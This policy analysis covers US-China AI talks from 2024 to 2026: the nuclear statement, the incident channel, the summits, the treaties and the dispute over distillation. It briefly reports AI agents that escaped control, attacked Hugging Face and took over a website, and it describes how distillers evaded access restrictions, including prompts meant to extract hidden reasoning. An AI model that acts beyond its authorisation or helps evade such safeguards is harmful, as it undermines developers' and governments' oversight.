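Since 2024, the United States and China have held two rounds of official talks, made one statement about nuclear weapons and promised to warn each other of AI incidents. They have also held a summit in Shenzhen, whose results they describe differently. They have not agreed to inspections, a compute limit or a penalty for cheating. Other governments have gone further on paper by writing a treaty, but China has not signed it.

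### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and exchanged views but made no specific promises, so there was nothing to enforce or check.

The United States and China came to the talks with different aims. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risk, while China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent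 AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. A Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa partly supports this, mentioning that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

Accounts differ on what the meeting covered. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI. Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University, says in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that it covered the risks of AI and its global governance. Sun also thinks the meeting made AI a standing item in official talks. That is generous, because the channel did not continue after the American president changed in January 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*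 (2025) calls the outcomes "modest".

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never stated this before, according to the NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (KIOS, 2024). In July 2026, Asia Society still considered the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

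The statement binds neither government, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. The diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each country would probably have followed it anyway, because letting a computer start a nuclear war is dangerous for whoever does it. The promise is therefore easy to keep, but it is weak evidence that the two governments could agree to a restraint that required them to give up something they wanted.

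Neither government can check the other's compliance. An inspector would have to see how each country orders a nuclear strike, which is among its best-kept secrets. The promise also covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the systems that inform it. A president who had ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still be making the decision, so the promise would be kept.

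### The restart in May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials have repeatedly described the results of these meetings in more detail than Chinese officials have.

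### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The first US-China talks on AI under Trump took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the teams.

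Expectations for the US-China talks were low. Triolo, the specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought the officials might agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Washington also wanted to raise its own complaints about the prospect of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos and the alleged distillation of American models, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

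The White House published its account of the summit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own in a statement. The table compares the two, taking the statement's wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

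| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

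The two governments made almost the same promises, but their accounts differ on whether they agreed what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Chinese ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had accepted the term, and it kept writing "AI".

The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an "SI incident" is probably any serious AI incident. Researchers use the term for AI far beyond human ability, and under that definition the channel would not cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A government could exploit the difference to avoid an embarrassing report, which is a good reason to define an incident by what happened rather than by how intelligent the system was.

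Neither text gives the other government a way to enforce it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had given no date for the channel to open. Outsiders can see whether the talks take place, but not whether a government reports all its serious incidents. The other government will often know only about incidents that reach its own networks.

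The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work overlaps with the AI safety channel because an accident with an AI agent could look like a military cyberattack to the country it affects.

### Plans for November

Before the next meeting, Chinese commentary was more ambitious than official statements. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It expected the two sides to discuss how to grade AI risks. It also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. A penalty for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts.

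The Chinese government did not publicly adopt this agenda. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a journalist asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

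### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about an hour. At least three versions of what they agreed on AI have appeared.

In the official readout, which is China's, Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is Xi's own position, and DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* shows that he used almost the same words at the White House in September. The readout also includes a joint pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and a plan to write an action plan for the whole relationship, but neither is specific enough to check.

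Bessent described a more concrete agreement, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as calling this very important. Such an agreement would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. But the published parts of the Chinese readout contain only Xi's general call for human control and do not mention military operations. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is safest to treat it as one participant's account of a conversation.

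Even if both governments confirmed the promise, its terms would be open to interpretation. A commander who approves a list of 500 targets chosen by a computer is "involved", even if he hasn't examined any of them. The word "major" would let each country decide which operations count. Checking compliance would be about as hard as it is for the nuclear statement, and there would be many more operations to check.

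The third version comes from Trump. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That site is not a strong source, but Trump made a similar announcement in the White House briefing room the next day. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, quotes him as promising "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

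Trump had sounded different in Shenzhen itself, where he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He may not consider rules between two governments globalist, so the positions are not strictly contradictory, but they do suggest that he has a short list in mind.

### The November session and the G20

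It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks, but no confirmation that it took place had appeared by early December. The governments may also count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised, which is how The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording in September. The presidents spoke for an hour, with Taiwan, farm goods and Iran also on the agenda, so their conversation is a poor substitute for a working session on how to test models.

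The next opportunity for further agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). By 4 December he was saying only that China would be represented in some way, the Greek site myportal.gr reported. If Xi attends, a definition of "minimum guardrails" and a date for opening the incident channel would both be useful results.

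### What a working incident channel needs

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let leaders exchange messages in a crisis that both already knew about. An AI channel is harder to make work because the government that has to give the warning may not know that anything has happened.

It therefore depends on domestic reporting duties. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the details of those duties matter. If both countries had required companies to report within 72 hours of an attack, OpenAI's report on the 11 July attack would have been due on 14 July, six days before the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI worked this out, the report would have been due on 23 July, a week after the victim had made the attack public. A good rule would require both victims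 and developers to report, and would accept incomplete early notices. Some incidents will still go unreported, whatever the deadline. According to ThePrint, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a message board for other agents.

The governments also need a threshold for notifying each other of incidents. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different ones. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one Australia reported would meet Triolo's threshold as soon as somebody discovered it, but might not meet Chan's.

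A low threshold would give more warning but also produce many minor reports, and officials who receive a false alarm every day may miss a serious one. The two thresholds could be combined, with technical staff exchanging notices of any unauthorised intrusion and ministers hearing only about those that caused serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have anything that touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure sent quickly to the two leaders.

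Triolo expects the United States and China to need dedicated technical staff to handle contact between them, perhaps in their AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. So far a finance minister and a vice-premier have led the talks. They can commit their governments, but they cannot be expected to analyse server logs at any hour. China would also have to choose one contact among several candidates, since its science ministry, internet regulator and industry ministry all supported the Geneva delegation. The staff would then have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

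The hardest requirement is protecting what Beijing and Washington disclose to each other. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. A rival that read a full report on an escaped agent would learn what the model can do, how it got out and which of the victim's defences failed. Companies would resist giving their own government such a report if they expected the other government to see it.

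A first notice could leave most of this out. It would need to cover:

- when the activity began and whether it has stopped
- which networks in the other country it reached
- technical signs that would help defenders find the agent
- a person to call.

Governments could keep the model's weights and the details of its training and escape within their own countries. They could also promise not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions or publish it without consent. Otherwise, each would have a reason not to send one.

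A notice also has to be believable. The Straits Times reported that the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An attacker could use the channel to claim that its attack was an accident, so the receiving government would want evidence, and the best evidence is probably that the activity stops soon after the call. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by AI Safety China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack, and proposes scenario exercises, held jointly or in parallel. Exercises would let the two governments check whether they understand a notice in the same way before a real accident.

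### The AI summits

The wider agreements have more participants, but they are not legally binding either. This includes everything governments have signed at the four large AI summits they have held since 2023.

At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also supported the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised in Seoul to set limits on the risk they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. One of them was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which has since published the weights of GLM-5.3. Each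 company sets its own limits, so a government cannot accuse a company of breaking its promise just because it disagrees with those limits.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved from safety to investment and access. China signed the final statement with about 60 others, while the United States and Britain refused. China and the United States both supported the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments. Support was broad partly because the declaration committed governments to less. It dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary projects.

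| Agreement | United States | China | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Joined | Joined | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Has not signed | On countries that ratify it |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Stayed out | Joined | No |
| UN scientific panel, 2025–26 | Voted against its membership | Supports it | No |
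| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Joined | Joined | No |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

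Countries that ratify must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to complain and report to the other members on what they have done. These reports are a form of monitoring, though each government writes its own.

The convention does little about the dangers that most worry the US and Chinese governments. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts most research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Each country can choose whether to directly apply the convention's duties to private companies or deal with those companies in another way. A government could therefore comply fully while a company on its territory trained a very dangerous model.

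### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies by consensus. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI every year without telling governments what to do. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

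The consensus ended in February 2026, when 117 countries in the Assembly voted for the panel's members and the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, by contrast, wants the UN to have the central role. Its Foreign Ministry repeated this on 28 September, when it also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

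The panel cannot inspect anyone, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could still help an agreement by giving governments that distrust American and Chinese companies a shared estimate of a danger to start from. Its usefulness will depend on what information developers share with it. American companies have the most information to share, but the US government opposed the panel.

### China's proposed organisation

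China also wants a permanent body of its own design. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed its founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of these countries has a company that trains frontier models.

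Chinese officials present the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and help poorer countries catch up. Many governments want that, and China can offer them its open-weight models. But an organisation without the United States cannot settle how the two leading powers restrain their companies. A rival proposal, raised at the G7 in June, for an American-led coalition to write AI rules could not settle this either. MacCarthy and Schonander, who mention the proposal, would keep both projects separate from the talks between the United States and China. That seems wise, since the two governments would otherwise bargain over them.

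### What smaller states can do on their own

Smaller countries cannot stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, but they have some influence. They can set conditions for companies that want to sell to their citizens, as the European Union does. A few control something developers need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Malaysian data centres. Their institutes can also test open-weight models, alone or through the international network.

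They could also set up a channel for reporting incidents to one another. Victims may learn of an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. If twenty governments exchanged short notices in a common format, they might recognise a misbehaving agent from the pattern of intrusions, even without information from American or Chinese officials. The United States and China could later adopt a format that others had already tested.

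Regional governments can act as well. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could start building trust and institutions with China while the federal government moves slowly. California is a plausible place to start because it already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and many of those developers have their headquarters there. But a state cannot make treaties, and California would need the federal government's consent before passing sensitive reports to the Chinese government.

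## What stands between the United States and China

Smaller governments can help prepare an agreement to limit frontier AI models, but it needs both the United States and China because their companies train most of those models. People who think such an agreement is unachievable point to six obstacles: the race itself, chip controls, accusations of copying, different ideas of risk, doubts about promises, and leaders who dislike limits. How serious each obstacle is depends on what the two governments are trying to agree on. A government would face some embarrassment if it warned that an AI agent had escaped, but it could lose the lead in AI if it accepted a verified limit on training.

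### What the main parties want

The Trump administration wants to win the AI race with China while avoiding accidents. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Ten days later he told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against Chinese models was to keep American laboratories at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, Epoch Times). Bessent sees no conflict between the two aims because, he said, keeping humans involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition".

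Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the leading companies to slow down, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead. In his September essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China". He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down.

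China's Foreign Ministry answered two days later. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

Liu Chong of CICIR has the more specific proposal of graded responses to rising risk, with American companies going first in disclosing risks.

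MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, ask for less. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making concessions. They call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it was useful at home, whatever the other did. In an earlier article, they report that their Brookings colleague Kyle Chan would add non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse and accidents.

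### The leader fears losing its lead, and the follower fears being frozen behind

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. A country that believes it can catch up has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it in second place, and the leader won't accept one that lets its rival close the gap. McGuire concludes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He thinks only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculation.

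Some invented numbers show why he might be right. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing, and racing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. The United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while China puts its own chance at 50%. Each accepts a limit only if its share of the 100 is at least what it expects from racing:

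United States: 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72

China: 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45

Together they want 117, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. The table shows two changes that would make a deal possible.

| Situation | United States wants | China wants | Total | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 | 45 | 117 | No |
| Pressure convinces China that its chance is only 20% | 72 | 18 | 90 | Yes |
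| Both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 30% | 56 | 35 | 91 | Yes |

McGuire's policy would work by lowering China's hopes in the race, but it could backfire if Chinese officials respond to tighter controls by spending more instead of giving up. The policy also needs a stopping point. Nobody in Washington gave Qian a clear figure for how large a lead would be enough, so the pressure could continue until it was too late for an agreement.

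The better reply to McGuire is that fear of a catastrophe can also bring the two sides together, without either having to admit that it is losing. With these numbers, a deal becomes possible once both put the risk above about 23%, which is another reason for shared tests. However, the calculation favors diplomacy because it assumes that a limit removes the danger completely and that nobody cheats.

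The two governments could still exchange warnings, since a notice about an escaped agent does not change which country is ahead. At the panel VOA covered, McGuire himself said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. But he thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Chip controls look like containment from Beijing

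Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. This suspicion is understandable, because Washington has repeatedly used national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

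American experts disagree about whether a safety dialogue with China requires tight export controls or looser ones, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. McGuire thinks it requires tight controls, because Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls have failed. He wants the two countries to reach an agreement on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, The Wire China reported.

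An obvious bargain would be "chips for safety", Singer and colleagues' term for the United States relaxing its chip controls in return for Chinese action on safety. Neither government seems eager for one. The American foreign-policy think tank NCAFP (2026) reported that Congress has steadily opposed selling China more advanced chips, and that Beijing was hesitant to buy even Nvidia's H200, partly because it feared new security vulnerabilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lee writes that earlier openings for H200 sales came to nothing because Beijing delayed purchases while officials debated whether buying the chips would deepen dependence on American technology. The Straits Times reported that in November Bessent still saw few Chinese orders for the H200. It is not Nvidia's best chip, so Beijing might be keener on a better one or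 on chipmaking machines.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that governments can keep the two subjects apart. They would have Washington keep its chip controls out of the safety talks and not use the talks to press China to stop publishing model weights, because Beijing would see that pressure as a trick to hold back its companies. Even McGuire agrees that tightening the controls need not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

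The Commerce Department released its rule on renting advanced chips abroad on 16 November. The rule did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later, when the two sides made a vague pledge to cooperate more on AI.

A limit on training compute cannot be negotiated separately from the dispute over chip sales, because it is a rule about chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips in Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials would ask why they should give that access to a country that refuses to sell them more. The United States could let China buy additional chips only for data centres that inspectors already monitor, so that it got something it could check in return for each sale. Congress might well refuse, and Beijing might still prefer its own chips.

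### The dispute over distillation

Companies routinely use distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models whose owners forbid it.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns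 to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the American claims "utterly groundless" the next day, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI companies. The table gives the agencies' main allegations, taken from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

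| Company | What the agencies allege | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, used for Kimi models | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code | No date reported |
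| StepFun | Extracting reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

The agencies also say that companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, because American developers usually hide that reasoning to make copying harder.

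The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says political leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

China's Commerce Ministry had already rejected such accusations in July, when American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. It argued that Chinese models came out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a Georgetown University translation with commentary, notes that the ministry denied distillation by Chinese companies while calling it widespread in both countries.

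The ministry answered more fully on 9 September, the day after the advisory. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It also objected to the user agreements, which shut out customers in whole regions.

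The argument about dates is partly convincing for the newest model. CyberScoop reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 for its Kimi models, including Kimi K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only on 9 June, and the government's order then took it offline until 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access before it launched Kimi K3. The argument does not apply to the older Claude and GPT models, which Moonshot could have queried for a year. A company that copies each generation as it appears can also stay close behind without copying the latest one.

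The charge of double standards is only partly fair. American companies that learn from Chinese open-weight models are using something the developers chose to publish, whereas the American complaint is about false accounts and disguised requests. China can reasonably argue that the regional bans are unfair, but that does little to justify the false accounts. However, the American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations who say the companies trained models on their work without permission.

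The dispute could also interfere with joint testing. The agencies suggest that American companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A foreign testing institute that sends thousands of unusual questions would look a lot like a distiller, and it could not trust its results if it thought the answers might be altered. The two governments could solve this by naming official testers whose accounts the companies must serve normally.

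The dispute has not stopped the two governments from talking. In its angry statement of 9 September, the Chinese ministry threatened countermeasures but also said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions". Later that month the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The dispute would be a greater threat to a limit on training, because a follower that could still copy the leader's models would keep catching up while both observed the limit. An agreement to limit training would therefore need its own rule on distillation.

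### What counts as a risk, and who should discuss it

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti. An American delegation would be neither able nor willing to help China protect its official ideology. According to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), the Trump administration has narrowed its own safety work to cybersecurity and alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

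A short shared list of AI dangers avoids most of these obstacles. Besides cyberattacks and weapons, MacCarthy and Schonander would include unreliable systems whose mistakes could badly damage critical infrastructure. Defective code in a power station's software is dangerous under either political system. Each country could still regulate other subjects at home.

A harder problem, Werbach notes, is that many dangerous uses of AI are also useful to armies and spies. Both governments fear a model that finds unknown software flaws, but neither is likely to give up using one. Frudd reports that the US military announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The two governments could still try to keep such tools away from criminals and terrorists and prevent accidents with their own, which is how Bessent described the talks in May. That approach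 would place no limit on the most capable users, the two states themselves.

The mismatched delegations at Geneva in 2024 also wanted different things. The Chinese officials hoped the United States would lift its export controls, according to Singer and colleagues. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some on the American side complained privately that the talks did not seriously engage with frontier risks. A few months later the United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, although technical staff would have been the natural participants. China did not set up a counterpart to the institutes until 2025, so there was no obvious body to invite, but Washington could have asked for individual experts.

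This is one of the easier obstacles to remove. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that both governments send senior officials and technical experts together. Some experts have already had practice in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University.

China also wants the United Nations to have the central role. Guo argues that exclusive blocs hold back innovation, especially in developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. The United States has mostly dismissed global bodies. Werbach thinks this will give China more influence in them, though the bodies themselves may matter less.

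But the two governments do not have to settle this first. A UN meeting can discuss principles and give poorer countries a voice, but it is a bad place to explain how an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California. China has accepted a bilateral dialogue while continuing to promote the UN, so it evidently does not think it has to choose between them.

### Whether either government can keep its promises

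Beijing has reason to doubt that an American policy will last. Washington has dropped the dialogue that Biden began, the Iran nuclear deal and, after 18 days, the order against Fable 5. On Taiwan, for example, Beijing hopes that Trump will change the official American position but is unlikely to offer much in return, according to NCAFP, because the next president could change it back.

The United States doubts that Beijing would consistently restrain Chinese companies. If the agencies are right that Beijing probably knew about the distillation campaigns and let them continue, Washington will wonder what else Beijing might overlook. China's leaders could promise to restrain their companies and then enforce the promise only when it suited them.

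China can make the same complaint about the United States, where testing models before release is voluntary. Both governments have power over their companies, as the order against Anthropic and China's export registration showed. But neither can know whether the other will use that power when the company is a national champion.

Parallel measures are the best response in the near term. If China requires its companies to report escaped AI agents because it wants to know about them anyway, it loses little when the United States changes its policy. Domestic laws would also help, because an American president can withdraw an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

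The United States and China could not establish a verified limit through parallel measures, because each would be giving up something it wanted. The limit would also have to stay in force after the leaders who signed it left office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next president would be responsible for more than half of a five-year agreement signed now. The tools for checking what happens inside data centres may need five years of serious work, so his successor would probably have to decide whether to use them. The current governments could fund that work without committing the next ones to anything.

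### Leaders who oppose limits

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Trump's stance in Shenzhen with Xi's call for coordination. But Vesti reports that Beijing treats safety rules at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and is not inclined to accept outside restrictions on development.

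If the United States slowed its AI development, China could continue at full speed. An American president who proposed a slowdown would have to explain to voters why a rival should benefit. Chinese leaders see AI as a way to make their industry more productive, and they would have to give their own officials a similar explanation if they proposed slowing down.

Trump's position has moved a little, though. Shortly after the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Testing a model for a few weeks before release would probably meet that condition, but a cap on training compute probably would not, because it would reduce the value of data centres that American companies are now building.

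Both governments also restrict their own companies when they see a danger, but they oppose letting another country decide how fast they may develop AI. A shared standard that each government applies through its own laws is easier to accept than an international regulator, even if both would place the same requirements on companies. This may help with tests and reporting, but it does not help much with a cap, since either leader would still have to tell a company to stop while it was ahead or catching up.

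### Which obstacles stop even a warning

The United States and China agreed in September to warn each other despite all six obstacles, but some of these obstacles could still prevent the warnings from arriving.

| Obstacle | Effect on an exchange of warnings | Effect on a verified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for the lead | Small | Blocks it while both expect to gain from racing |
| Chip controls | Small if the talks leave them out | Blocks it, because the limit would apply to chips |
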